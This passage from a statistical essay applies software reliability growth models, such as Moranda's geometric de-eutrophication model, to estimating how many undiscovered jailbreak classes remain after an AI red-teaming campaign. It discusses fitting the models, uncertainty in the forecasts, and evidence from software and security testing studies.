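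*Infinite-failure models for a finite world* (Jones and Gregory, 1994) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Engineers had associated infinite-failure models with poor repairs or very uneven use of the software. The simulations showed that these models could also suit systems with perfect or nearly perfect repair and mostly uniform use. A discovery curve that keeps rising therefore doesn't mean that a developer's patches are failing.

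The total also depends on what makes the rate fall, which in the model above is each fix. Moranda proposed another version for software teams that report only the number of faults per week or month. As Farr describes it, the expected number of finds in the i-th period is D k^(i−1), where D is now the expected number in the first period. The rate falls when a new period begins, however many faults testers have found. With five expected finds in the first week and k = 0.8, the expected total over all weeks is 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25. An analyst who fitted this version to a bounty's weekly counts would get a finite total because the model ties the decline to the calendar. If the testers then doubled their hours, the formula would not account for the extra effort.

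### A separate rate for each class

Moranda's formula describes the system as a whole. In the per-fault version, each fault has a rate of its own. If we rank jailbreak classes from the easiest to find to the hardest, the a-th class has the rate

pₐ = p₁ d^(a−1)

where p₁ is the rate of the easiest class and d is a factor between 0 and 1. Wagner and Fischer (2006), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, built a forecasting model on this formula at Siemens, where d had come out between 0.92 and 0.96 in past projects. They measured effort in "incidents", each of which is one task performed with the software, and pₐ is the probability that fault a causes a failure in one incident. The chance that fault a has appeared within t incidents is 1 − (1 − pₐ)^t, and adding up these chances over all faults gives the expected number of finds. They too assumed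 infinitely many faults, but had to impose an upper limit before a computer could do the sum. They admit that this limit is in some sense a third parameter.

When effort is measured continuously, such as in hours, the chance of having found class a by time t is 1 − exp(−pₐt). Miller calls models of this kind exponential order statistic models. Each class has an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time, and the discovery record lists these times from earliest to latest. There can be infinitely many classes as long as their rates have a finite sum. Jelinski and Moranda's model is a special case with equal rates.

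The per-fault version leads to Moranda's formula if testers find the classes strictly in order, easiest first. Before any fix, the total discovery rate is

p₁ + p₁d + p₁d² + … = p₁/(1 − d)

After the developer has fixed the n easiest classes, the sum starts at p₁dⁿ, so the total is

p₁dⁿ/(1 − d)

Each fix multiplies the total discovery rate by d. This is Moranda's model with D = p₁/(1 − d) and k = d. For example, p₁ = 0.02 and d = 0.8 give a starting rate of 0.1 finds an hour, the same as in the table.

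The per-fault version also shows how little the infinite tail matters. In this example, all the classes beyond the fiftieth have a combined rate of about one find per 700,000 hours, so red-teamers could not tell in any campaign whether the system had 50 classes or infinitely many.

Testers find classes in a partly random order. The chance that the next find is a particular class equals that class's share of the total rate of all classes not yet found. The easiest class starts with a share of 1 − d, or 20% at d = 0.8, so the first find is a different class 80% of the time. About a third of the time, the first find is outside the five easiest classes.

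Fixing a hard-to-find class barely lowers the total discovery rate, so the rate falls more slowly at first than Moranda's formula predicts. Averaged over the possible first finds, the first fix multiplies the rate by 2d/(1 + d), which is 0.89 at d = 0.8. Testers usually find the easy classes they missed soon afterwards, and in the long run each find lowers the rate by the same proportion as in Moranda's formula, but from a higher level. After 500 hours the per-fault version predicts about 13 finds and Moranda's about 11, even though both start at 0.1 an hour with a factor of 0.8. Miller shows that when rates are approximately geometric, the discovery rate eventually becomes proportional to 1/t, so the total number of finds still grows logarithmically.

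Random order also makes the successive waits depend on one another. An unusually long wait for the second find suggests that the first fix removed one of the easiest classes and left a low total rate, in which case the third find will probably be slow too. Miller notes that a system with three or more faults of unequal rates can never produce independent waits. Moranda's model assumes independent waits, so the two versions are different models, even though they share a formula when classes appear in order.

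The difference also affects the residual count. In Moranda's model a floor rate can apply only to the system, while in the per-fault version it can apply to each class. With the numbers above, the system's rate stays above 0.001 an hour until the 21st find, but only 14 classes have individual rates above 0.001. A report that gives a floor rate therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the system or to each class.

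### Four assumptions behind the forecast

Using either version to forecast jailbreaks requires four assumptions: steady search, separate discovery, clean repair and geometric decline.

Steady search means that an hour of testing has the same chance of hitting a given open class in the last week as in the first. If testers change their habits, the rates change even though the system has not. Miller points out that exponential waits can also fail when inputs drift over time or depend on earlier ones. Tian (2018) concludes in the lecture slides *Software Reliability and Safety* that independent waits imply randomized testing. Red-teamers instead choose each attempt based on the last one, and a campaign may begin with volunteers and end with specialists or automated attackers.

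Separate discovery means that finding one class makes no other class easier or harder to find. Lyu defends this assumption for software by arguing that programmers introduce faults, and users trigger them, more or less at random. Lyu also cites an analysis of failure data from 15 projects that found no significant correlation between failures. Lyu concedes that one fault can block access to code that contains others, but treats this as a minor effect in system testing.

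Neither part of that defence applies well to jailbreaks. A tester who finds a weakness deliberately looks for others like it, so one discovery can raise the rate at which similar weaknesses are found. Blocking may also be more common, because many commercial systems have several layers of safeguards. If the input filter always stops a tester, the tester will never learn what the output filter would have missed.

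Clean repair means that each fix takes effect at once, removes exactly one class and creates no new ones. Farr finds such a perfect repair process hard to imagine. If fixes are merely slow, analysts can ignore repeats of known faults. Farr also describes a modified geometric model for faults counted in batches, in which the rate stays constant during each testing interval and then falls according to the total found so far. This version would suit a developer who patches every two weeks.

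Fixes that remove more or less than one class, like the Anthropic design change that addressed two attack families, are a bigger problem for the model. Faults can also interact. Miller reports that G. E. Migneault, in experiments at a NASA laboratory, saw programs with two bugs fail at a higher rate than the summed rates of two versions with one bug each. Fixing either bug would therefore have reduced the failures caused by the other. Similarly, two jailbreak techniques might work only in combination, so a patch against one would disable both.

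A fix or an update can also open new holes. Tian expects repairs to introduce fewer faults than they remove, which still allows improvement, and lists a variant of Moranda's model that adds a constant to the rate:

λᵢ = D k^(i−1) + c

If new features kept creating jailbreak classes, adding c = 0.01 finds per hour, testers would keep finding at least one class per 100 hours indefinitely. The discovery curve would eventually rise in a straight line instead of flattening.

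The independence assumption is that finding or fixing one class leaves the discovery rate of every other class unchanged. It combines separate discovery and clean repair. The per-fault version requires it directly, because each class keeps its own rate until that class is fixed. Moranda's formula requires only that each fix cut the total rate by the same proportion, which could happen even if every patch removed three related classes. In that case the formula might fit the past well, but its forecast would be of future finds and patches, and would understate the number of classes by a factor of three.

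Geometric decline means that the proportion is the same every time, so in the per-fault version each class is harder to find than the previous one by a constant factor. Miller finds it hard to imagine accidental mistakes following such an exact pattern and suggests adding random noise to the rates. *A generalized geometric de-eutrophication software reliability model* instead lets the improvement from each fix vary at random, which fitted most of the software data sets better than Moranda's fixed factor. The improvement would vary somewhat even if the underlying rates were perfectly geometric, because a fix helps more when testers happen to find an easy class.

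A flattening curve is weak evidence for geometric decline, because the model's other three assumptions already produce a flattening curve. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) describes a theorem that, under steady random testing with immediate, perfect fixes, software's expected failure rate falls smoothly and ever more slowly, whatever mixture of fault rates it started with. Conversely, almost any curve that declines this way could come from some mixture of rates. The paper concludes that forecasts based on a single family of curves cannot be justified. In a red-teaming campaign, several curves may therefore fit the classes found so far but predict different numbers of new classes in the next thousand hours.

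## Fitting the model and calculating what remains

Fitting the geometric model means estimating the starting rate D and the decay factor k from the waits between finds. Everything else, including the forecast of what remains, can be calculated from those two numbers.

In the earlier example, D = 0.1 finds an hour and k = 0.8. If testers have found ten classes and each wait equaled its mean, the waits rose from 10 hours for the first class to 75 for the tenth, about 333 hours in all. Real logs are never this regular, but this example makes it easy to see which uncertainties would remain even with good data.

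### Two equations for two unknowns

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of D and k that would have made the observed waits most probable. The waits are independent and exponential, so the likelihood of a log with waits t₁ to tₙ is the product of n exponential densities:

L(D, k) = Dⁿ k^(n(n−1)/2) exp(−D Σ k^(i−1) tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all n waits. Gaudoin, in *Fiabilité des Systèmes et des Logiciels*, a set of lecture notes on software reliability, finds the maximum by setting the derivatives of log L to zero. This gives one equation for each unknown:

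D = n / Σ k^(i−1) tᵢ

Σ (i−1) k^(i−1) tᵢ / Σ k^(i−1) tᵢ = (n−1)/2

The first equation calculates D by dividing the number of finds by the total adjusted hours. The adjustment converts each wait to the length it would have had at the starting rate. For example, the fifth wait in the invented log lasted 24.4 hours and came after four fixes, so multiplying it by 0.8⁴ gives 10 hours. Each of the ten waits converts to 10 hours, for a total of 100 adjusted hours, so D is 10/100, or 0.1.

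The second equation can be pictured as a plank marked from 0 to 9, with each shrunken wait placed as a weight at the number of fixes that came before it. The left-hand side is the point where the plank balances, and the right-hand side is its middle, 4.5. With the correct k, the shrunken waits all have the same mean, so the plank should balance near the middle. In the example it balances at exactly 4.5 when k = 0.8. At k = 1 the late waits keep their full length and the balance point moves to 6.2, while at k = 0.6 they shrink too much and it moves to 2.4. A computer tries values of k until the plank balances at its middle. Wittmann's *moranda.geometric* documents a free function that does this in the statistics program R.

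Real logs rarely end at a find. *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment* (Li, 2023) gives the likelihood for a log that ends with an unfinished wait. If testers have worked u hours since the last find, the analyst adds kⁿu to both sums of shrunken waits and nkⁿu to the numerator of the second equation, but leaves the number of finds at n. Suppose the invented campaign continues for another 200 hours without a find. The estimate of k falls from 0.8 to 0.73, and the mean wait for the next find rises from 93 hours to about 175. An analyst who ended the log at the tenth find would miss this evidence of improvement. However, even if the mean wait were still 93 hours, a gap of at least 200 hours would occur about 12% of the time.

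Some programmes publish only weekly counts. Li, Dohi and Okamura (2023), in *Software reliability analysis via geometric de-eutrophication models with group data*, showed how to fit the geometric model to such counts by maximum likelihood, which they say nobody had done before. The likelihood uses the probability of going from one cumulative count to the next in each interval, so the analyst doesn't need the exact time of each find.

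The per-fault version, in which each class has its own rate, is much harder to fit this way. The log records when finds occurred but not where each class ranks from easiest to hardest, so the likelihood is a sum over every possible assignment of classes to ranks. Wagner and Fischer found no efficient way to maximise it, so they chose the parameters that brought the model's cumulative curve closest to the observed one.

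Chance can also make the waits seem to get shorter, which pushes the estimate of k above 1. With ten finds and a true k of 0.9, this would happen roughly one time in six. An analyst therefore needs to check whether a constant discovery rate could have produced the apparent decline. In *Statistical analysis of the geometric de-eutrophication software-reliability model*, Gaudoin and Soler (1992) derive a test for reliability growth from the distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimator of the model's main parameter. The same distribution gives exact confidence intervals, which keep their stated coverage even with few finds. They also propose least-squares formulas that give estimates without a numerical search.

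The balance point provides a rougher test. If the rate had stayed constant (k = 1), the plank would balance at 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. The invented log balances at 6.2, about two standard deviations later. Even though the discovery rate fell by almost 90% over the campaign, ten finds give only moderate evidence that it fell at all.

### Forecasts from ten finds

After ten fixes, the discovery rate in the example is 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.0107 finds an hour, and the mean wait for the eleventh class is 93 hours. To forecast further finds, the analyst can reuse the logarithmic formula for the discovery curve with this current rate in place of D:

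further finds in t hours ≈ ln(1 + 0.0107t × 0.25) / ln(1.25)

where 0.25 is (1 − k)/k. This gives about 6 new classes in the next 1,000 hours, 15 in the next 10,000 and 35 in the next million. A million hours is roughly a year's work for 500 full-time testers, so the last figure may matter for a model that many people will attack after its release.

The developer may also want to know how much testing it would take to make finds suitably rare. In the geometric model, the mean wait for the next find is

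1/D + ((1 − k)/k) × expected effort so far

or 10 hours plus a quarter of the effort in the example. To reach a mean wait of 1,000 hours, testers would need to spend about 3,960 hours in total, of which they have spent 333. Boland and Singh go a step further and use their exact formulas to find the best time to release software under a given cost structure.

Another way to count what remains is to set a floor rate and count only the unfound classes above it. In the per-fault version, the easiest class has a rate of 0.02 finds an hour, the 24th about one find per 8,500 hours, and the 25th about one per 10,600. If the floor is one find per 10,000 hours, 24 classes are above it. If testers have found only the ten easiest, 14 of those remain.

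The count doesn't depend much on the order of discovery. It stays at 14 as long as all ten classes found so far are above the floor. The classes below the floor have a combined rate of about 0.0005 an hour, so the expected number that testers would find in 333 hours is only about 0.16.

The floor-rate count of 14 is close to the 10,000-hour forecast of 15, but they cover different sets of classes. In the per-fault version, another 10,000 hours of red-teaming would uncover about 13 of the 14 classes above the floor and about four rarer ones.

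### A finite total from the same finds

The equal-faults model of Jelinski and Moranda gives a very different answer. Suppose it has the same rates as the geometric model before the first find and before the tenth, 0.1 and 0.0134 an hour. In that model the tenth rate is (N − 9)/N times the first, so

(N − 9)/N = 0.8⁹ = 0.134

and N = 10.4. Ten classes have been found, so less than one remains. A developer using this model would conclude that the search was almost over, while one using the geometric model would expect six more classes in the next 1,000 hours.

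The first ten finds are poor evidence for choosing between these models. They would take 333 hours on average under the geometric model and 255 under the equal-faults model. That 78-hour difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation between campaigns is about 123 hours under the geometric model. The models differ most in the middle of the series. For example, the mean wait before the fifth find is 24 hours under the geometric model and 16 under the equal-faults model. But each campaign includes only one such wait, and it could easily last 5 hours or 50 under either model.

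Maximum likelihood is no better at separating the geometric and equal-faults models. Although the invented log follows the geometric model's average waits exactly, it is only about 1.15 times as probable under the best geometric fit as under the best equal-faults fit, which has N = 10.6. Even within the equal-faults model, an approximate 95% interval for N runs from 10 to infinity.

If an analyst refitted the model as the campaign went on, each time matching the first and latest rates, the estimated total would stay just above the number already found. In the example, N is 6.8 after five finds, 8.9 after eight, 10.4 after ten and 12.0 after twelve. A single fit can therefore make testing look nearly finished, but a rising series of estimates is a warning that the rarer classes are harder to find than the model assumes.

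The finite model can also fail in the opposite direction. *Software models* reports that the maximum-likelihood estimate of N is occasionally infinite and often misleading, and that a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior beliefs, often predicts better. *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981) traces many of the nonsensical results to data in which reliability was getting worse, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite estimate. In terms of the plank, the balance point at k = 1 must lie beyond the middle, which is also the condition for the geometric estimate of k to be below 1.

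Gaudoin's notes show the same contrast by fitting both models to an example log of 24 software failures. The equal-faults model gives a total of 34 faults, of which ten remain, and a mean wait of 602 hours until the next failure. The geometric model, with k = 0.936, gives no finite total and a mean wait of 620 hours. Over the next 10,000 hours, the equal-faults model predicts about 8 more failures and the geometric model about 11, but over the next 100,000 hours they predict about 10 and 38. Either model would therefore be adequate for planning the next month of testing, but they differ too much over the long run to be used interchangeably for deciding whether the program is nearly free of faults.

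Massie (1990), in *Software Maturity Model Validation, Phase II*, found a similar pattern in 85 failures of a US Army communications system. The geometric model predicted the next failure in 4.4 days when fitted by maximum likelihood and 4.9 days when fitted by least squares. A model with a finite number of faults gave a similar forecast of about one failure every five days, but it estimated that 176 faults remained undiscovered under maximum likelihood and 257 under least squares. The 95% interval around the maximum likelihood estimate was 168 to 183, which excludes the least squares estimate. Such an interval reflects the uncertainty within one fit but not the uncertainty from the choice of model and fitting method.

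Both cases involve real or realistic software logs, where nobody knows the true failure process. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, generated failures from a known constant rate. Over the first 100 units of time, the constant rate predicts 50 failures and a logarithmic curve 47. The scatter in the data was at least as large as the gap between the two curves, and Miller judged that both would probably pass a statistical test. Over the next 100 units, the constant rate predicts 50 more failures and the logarithmic curve about 27. Two models that fit past finds similarly well can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two in their forecasts, even over a period no longer than the one already observed.

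### How much ten finds can reveal

Suppose the analyst somehow knew that the geometric model was right. The estimate of k would still be imprecise, because each wait is a single draw from a widely scattered distribution. With many finds, the standard error of ln(1/k) is approximately

√(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

which depends only on the number of finds, regardless of how many hours they took. For ten finds it is 0.11. In the example ln(1/k) is 0.223, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.439, which corresponds to values of k between about 0.65 and 0.99. The first value means that each fix removes a third of the remaining discovery rate, and the second means that it removes less than 1%.

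The discovery rate is more certain in the middle of the series than at either end, because changing k tilts the fitted line around the middle. The table keeps the middle rate at 0.037 finds an hour, as in the example, and varies only k.

| Quantity after ten finds | Low end, k ≈ 0.645 | Best estimate, k = 0.8 | High end, k ≈ 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait for the next find | 305 hours | 93 hours | 28 hours |
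| New classes in 1,000 hours | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| New classes in 10,000 hours | 7 | 15 | about 175 |
| Unfound classes above one find per 10,000 hours | 6 | 14 | about 130 |

The mean wait varies by a factor of about 11 across the table, the 1,000-hour forecast by about 13 and the 10,000-hour forecast by about 25. An error in k matters more in longer forecasts because the model applies k again after every future find. The ranges would be wider if the middle rate also varied. A developer who reported only the best estimate, six new classes in 1,000 hours, would hide most of this uncertainty.

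The standard-error formula is an approximation for large samples. *Development of Confidence Limits by Pivotal Functions for Estimating Software Reliability* (Dotson, 1987) replaces it with confidence limits that hold for small samples. The ratio of the estimated current rate to the true rate has a distribution that depends only on the number of finds, so Dotson estimated that distribution by simulating 100,000 logs for each number of finds, without needing to know the true D or k.

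For ten finds, Dotson's table gives a 90% confidence interval for the true rate that runs from a quarter of the estimate to 2.8 times the estimate. In the example, the mean wait for the next find could therefore be between 33 and 371 hours. The actual wait also varies by chance around that mean, so its 90% prediction interval is wider, from about 4 to 490 hours. The large-sample approximation treats the estimated rate as exact, which lowers the upper limit for the actual wait to 279 hours. A developer using that approximation might take 300 hours without a find as a sign that the safeguards had improved beyond the forecast, even though such a wait falls within the small-sample prediction interval.

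These limits assume that the waits are exponential. Dotson also simulated waits from other distributions and counted how often the 90% limits contained the next wait. When very long waits were much more common than in an exponential distribution, coverage fell to about 70% in the most extreme case. When waits were more regular, coverage rose above 99%. Dotson concluded that analysts should use the model only where they have established that waits are exponential, which is hard to do with ten observations.

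More finds would narrow the interval for k quickly. The R function's example has 136 software failures and gives k = 0.977, with a 95% interval of about 0.973 to 0.981. But Dotson notes that software test records with 50 or more failures were uncommon, and jailbreak classes may be rarer than software failures. In the invented campaign, six more finds after the first ten would halve the standard error, but they would take about 1,050 hours on average, three times as long as the first ten. The developer would also have to change nothing in the system during that time except to fix what the testers found.

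## How geometric decay has fared in software and security testing

A red-teaming campaign happens only once, so nobody can see how its discovery curve might have differed by chance. In the early 1980s, engineers at Boeing Computer Services, working for NASA, got around this problem for ordinary software by testing small programs, fixing the faults as they appeared, then restoring the original faulty programs and starting again. *Good enough reliability models*, a 2024 post on the blog Shape of Code, argues that the field has not advanced beyond the first report on these experiments.

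### Fifty runs of the same program

Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, studied six programs written by two programmers, who each solved the same three problems. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, added six new programs and retested two of the old ones with a different mix of inputs. The problems included satellite geometry and missile tracking.

In each run, a computer fed random inputs to both the new program and an older one that had been in use for some time. If the answers differed, the team recorded how many inputs had passed since the last failure, fixed the fault and continued. The run ended when the team found a fault too costly to fix or reached a limit on the number of inputs. They then restored all the faults and began again with new random inputs. The second study had 50 such runs for each program.

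Single runs were erratic. For one of the satellite programs, the waits between failures were 2, 61, 39, 23 and 172 inputs in one run, and 1, 7, 53 and 12 in another. Combining the runs gives much steadier rates. The table shows three of the programs, labelled by programmer.

| Faults fixed | Satellite program B: failures per 1,000 inputs | Satellite program D | Missile program E |
|---|---|---|---|
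| 0 | 394 | 704 | 769 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 407 | 562 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 39.7 | 101 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 24.5 | 61.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.48 |

If each fix multiplies the failure rate by the same factor, the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line. Both studies found nearly straight lines. In the second, the logarithm fell by 0.5 to 1.5 per fix (decay factors of 0.61 to 0.22), except for two problems that seemed too simple to produce enough faults.

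A nearly straight trend can still include large jumps. Program E's third fix cut its failure rate by 39%, while its fourth cut it by a factor of 80. Program B's fixes became steadily less effective. The first multiplied the failure rate by 0.05, the third by 0.51 and the fifth by 0.73. Over all five fixes, B's average decay factor is 0.35, but without the first fix it is 0.57. An analyst who used 0.35 to forecast B's next few failures would probably expect too much improvement.

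Nagel and colleagues recognised that including several easily triggered faults can distort the slope. A fault that causes failures on a third of all inputs mostly shows that the programmer barely checked the program. Red-teaming has the same problem with jailbreaks so easy that anyone would find them within minutes. Including or excluding them could change the decay factor more than any later discovery.

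The slope varied less between programmers than the starting rate did. Programmer D, who had over 20 years of experience, wrote a missile program that initially failed on 1.3 of every 1,000 inputs, compared with 769 for E's version. Yet the failure rates of the four programs for this problem had fairly similar slopes. If AI safeguards behaved the same way, better safeguards would start with a lower discovery rate, but each fix would reduce that rate by about the same proportion.

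The team also tested what happens when users change their habits. They took two satellite programs from the first study and chose more locations near the equator. One fault that had caused about 10 failures per 1,000 inputs never appeared, and another became more than five times as frequent. The overall failure rates still declined in a similar pattern. Likewise, a new group of red-teamers might produce a similar discovery curve to an earlier group's while finding the classes in a different order, so similar curves are weak evidence that both groups are finding the same classes.

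Nagel and colleagues also checked Moranda's assumption that waits are independent and exponential. They showed mathematically that waits can be neither exactly independent nor exactly exponential when faults have different rates and appear in random order. In the data, the exponential distribution was a good approximation except for the longest waits. Independence was a worse approximation. Most correlations between successive waits were small and positive, but a few exceeded 0.5. The team had expected a long total wait to make the next wait slightly shorter, but the per-fault version of the geometric model predicts positive correlations.

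### Forecasts of the next failure

A straight line fitted to past failure rates is useful for estimating what remains only if it also predicts future failure rates. Nagel and colleagues compared three forecasting methods at points where the same set of faults had been fixed in many runs, so that they could measure the next failure rate accurately.

The first method gives an upper bound on the next rate. It assumes only that fixes never make the program worse, so the next rate can be no higher than the current one. The analyst calculates the average rate over the last wait, the last two waits, the last three and so on, then takes the lowest:

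bound = the smallest value of m / (sum of the last m waits)

For example, if the last three waits were 40, 100 and 60 hours, the rates over the last one, two and three waits are 1/60, 2/160 and 3/200 finds per hour. The lowest is 2/160, or one find per 80 hours.

When averaged over the runs that reached each point, this bound was above the observed next rate in every case, typically about five times as high. The report's summary counts 14 cases, while its tables list 15. But a red team has only one run, and in 11 of the 15 listed cases, at least one run gave a supposed upper bound below the observed rate.

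The second method is closer to a geometric forecast because it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the past rates and extends it by one fix. Nagel and colleagues measured the next rate and calculated a 95% confidence interval for it. The forecast fell inside that interval 53% of the time, even though the line used rates estimated from up to 50 runs. Its worst miss was for program E after four fixes, when it predicted about 22 failures per 1,000 inputs but the observed rate was 0.74 per 1,000, because the last of the frequent faults had just been removed.

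The third method starts with the program's original failure rate and subtracts the rates of the faults already fixed. Its forecasts fell inside the interval in four of six cases but were below the observed rate in all six. The method estimates a small number by subtracting large, uncertain ones, and the result was sometimes negative. It also requires a separate rate for each fault, which a campaign that patches every class on first discovery can't supply.

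All three methods forecast only the next failure, while estimating a residual count requires forecasting much further ahead. The experiments support the geometric model as a rough description of several fixes, but they give much less support to a precise forecast from one series.

### Replications and interacting faults

Dunham and Pierce (1986), in *An experiment in software reliability*, repeated the Boeing method on radar-tracking software. They again found an approximately straight line and faults whose rates differed significantly. Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, then automated the repairs and ran three of these programs 100 times each, with up to 10,000 inputs per run.

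One program initially failed on 81% of inputs. By its eighth stage, after seven corrections, it failed on about one input in 36,000. The average decay factor was 0.23 per correction, close to the steepest declines in the Boeing study. Another program had only one known fault, so there was no curve to fit.

The faults appeared in a fairly consistent order. A program with 12 faults could pass through 4,095 faulty versions as testers removed them, but the 100 runs produced only 45. Moranda's model would apply exactly if faults always appeared from easiest to hardest, and the small number of versions suggests that these programs came reasonably close. The order was probably this regular because the faults differed greatly in frequency. Jailbreak classes that differ less in how easy they are to find would appear in a less predictable order.

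Dunham and Lauterbach counted all the faults fixed at the same time as one correction. The program with the decay factor of 0.23 had 17 valid faults, but no run had more than eight corrections. The straight line therefore describes the effect of each round of repair, and it would be less steep if the horizontal axis counted individual faults.

The replications also produced unusually detailed evidence about faults that interact. Dunham and Lauterbach noticed that they could sometimes correct a failure by fixing either of two apparently unrelated faults. They investigated one such pair by running three versions of a program on the same 1.72 million inputs. One version contained both faults, and the other two contained one each.

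The version with both faults failed on 5,021 inputs. The versions with a single fault gave the correct answer on 4,990 of these, so fixing either fault would have corrected nearly all the known failures. It would also have caused about 1,500 new failures on inputs that had worked before, because the two faults had been masking each other. The total number of failures would still have fallen by about 70%, but most of the remaining ones would have been new. A programmer who checked only the known failures might reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

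Dunham and Lauterbach concluded that any change to a program casts doubt on all its earlier tests. A developer who patches a model and retries only the jailbreaks that had worked would see only the improvement. To find any new weaknesses, the developer would also have to retry attacks that had failed before. Dunham and Lauterbach did not know how common such interactions were, so their experiment can't show how much a typical forecast should allow for them.

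### Steady forecasts for larger products

The NASA programs were small, and most had fewer than a dozen faults. Wagner and Fischer tested the per-fault version of the geometric model on larger products. They used system-test records from three US defence projects and field-trial records from two Siemens products (a telecommunications system and a web application). For each project, they fitted the model to the early failures, forecast the total number by the end, and repeated the forecast as more data came in. They compared the results with those of four established reliability models.

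The geometric model gave reasonable forecasts for all the projects, but for each project at least one other model did better. The Littlewood-Verrall model was very accurate overall, but for one Siemens project its error was about six times the true number of failures. Wagner and Fischer left that project out of the model's combined score. Another model gave the weakest forecasts for one of the defence projects.

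Steady forecasts are useful because an analyst can't tell early in a project which model will suit it. But the geometric model's consistency across only five projects could easily be luck. According to Shape of Code, there is too little public data to show that any reliability model consistently predicts better than the others, and nearly all of that data comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

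Past Siemens projects also had much higher decay factors (0.92 to 0.96) than the NASA programs. At those values, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 28 to 56 fixes, compared with the usual two to five in the Boeing experiments. A plausible reason is that each fault in a large product accounts for a smaller share of all failures.

### Do security holes run out?

Users come across ordinary faults by accident, but people usually have to look for security holes. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether this searching leaves attackers noticeably fewer holes to find. If it does, reports of holes in a given version of a product should become rarer as that version ages.

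Rescorla used a public vulnerability database from May 2003 to examine four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The number of vulnerabilities ranged from 39 for FreeBSD to 111 for Windows NT. For each system, Rescorla fitted a straight line and an exponential curve, which implies a finite total, to the number of vulnerabilities reported each quarter. Neither showed a statistically significant decline for any system. The Windows NT counts were so irregular that the exponential fit failed.

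Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, but they could not rule out a substantial decline either. The exponential fits for the other three systems correspond to half-lives of about 8.4 years for Solaris, 2.1 for FreeBSD and 1.7 for Red Hat, but the standard errors were between 70% and 96% of the estimates. With so few reports per quarter, random variation could hide even a discovery rate that halved every two years.

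Pooling 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs gave a clearer decline. The fitted curve has a half-life of about 2.8 years, although Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. The curve also implies an original total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, which would mean people had already found 91% of them. Rescorla gave reasons to distrust this result. Many of the programs were only a few years old, so nobody could yet have found a ten-year-old vulnerability in them. The resulting shortage of old vulnerabilities makes it look as if vulnerabilities are running out.

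In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter responded with more careful data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers give unusual priority to security. They used its source-code history to work out when each vulnerability had entered the code. Their study covered seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 87 of which were already in version 2.3.

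Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow enough that half of the reported vulnerabilities took more than 2.6 years to surface, and the downward trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla's records for FreeBSD and Red Hat covered about three years, so a similar decline would probably have gone unnoticed. His records for Windows NT and Solaris covered nearly seven years, so the length of the record alone can't explain why the results for those systems were different.

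Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models on the original vulnerabilities. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably. In that model the discovery rate falls exponentially with the expected number of finds, which makes it a smooth version of Moranda's geometric model. This result is probably the most direct support for geometric decay in security data. The estimated rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024 over 87 reports. That is an average decay factor of about 0.991 per report, so each report and fix lowered the rate by less than 1%.

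| Evidence | What testers searched | Approximate decay factor | Fixes needed to cut the rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel and colleagues | Small programs, random inputs | 0.22 to 0.61 | 2 to 5 |
| Dunham and Lauterbach | One radar program, random inputs | 0.23 | 2 |
| Wagner and Fischer | Siemens products | 0.92 to 0.96 | 28 to 56 |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD's original code, security only | 0.991 | about 270 |

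The rows count different things, and the Siemens factor compares the rates of individual faults, while the others describe the whole system. Even allowing for these differences, the range is too wide to apply a decay factor from software to jailbreaks. A developer would have to estimate the factor from earlier campaigns on similar safeguards, with similar testers and the same rule for grouping jailbreaks.

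The logarithmic model fitted to the OpenBSD data has no finite total, so it can't show what share of the vulnerabilities had been found. Ozment and Schechter nevertheless interpret its "purification level" of 67.6% as the share of original vulnerabilities found, which would put the total at about 129, with 42 left. If we extend the model's rates for another seven and a half years, it predicts about 52 more reports, which is already more than 42. The estimated rates support a more modest conclusion, that the discovery rate had fallen by 53%.

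An earlier forecast for OpenBSD, in Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, came from a trend fitted to fewer reports and was too optimistic. According to a note later added to the paper, more data showed that the decline started later and was slower than predicted. A developer who relied on the first forecast would have stopped searching too soon.

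Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They found that both became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. New code also adds vulnerabilities. In the first OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities were introduced in later versions, and a curve fitted only to the original code leaves them out.

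### Who is searching, and how hard

The OpenBSD discovery rate is measured per day, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. If searching had also fallen by 53%, the remaining vulnerabilities would have been just as easy to find as the first ones. If searching had doubled, the rate per hour of search would have fallen by about 76%. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not correct for effort or skill. Rescorla had the same problem, since the only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, the quantity under study.

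In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, looking for signs that fixes became rarer as vulnerabilities became harder to find and repair. For Mozilla, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may produce more fixes, or more reports may bring in more people. Either way, the number of fixes alone is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities are left.

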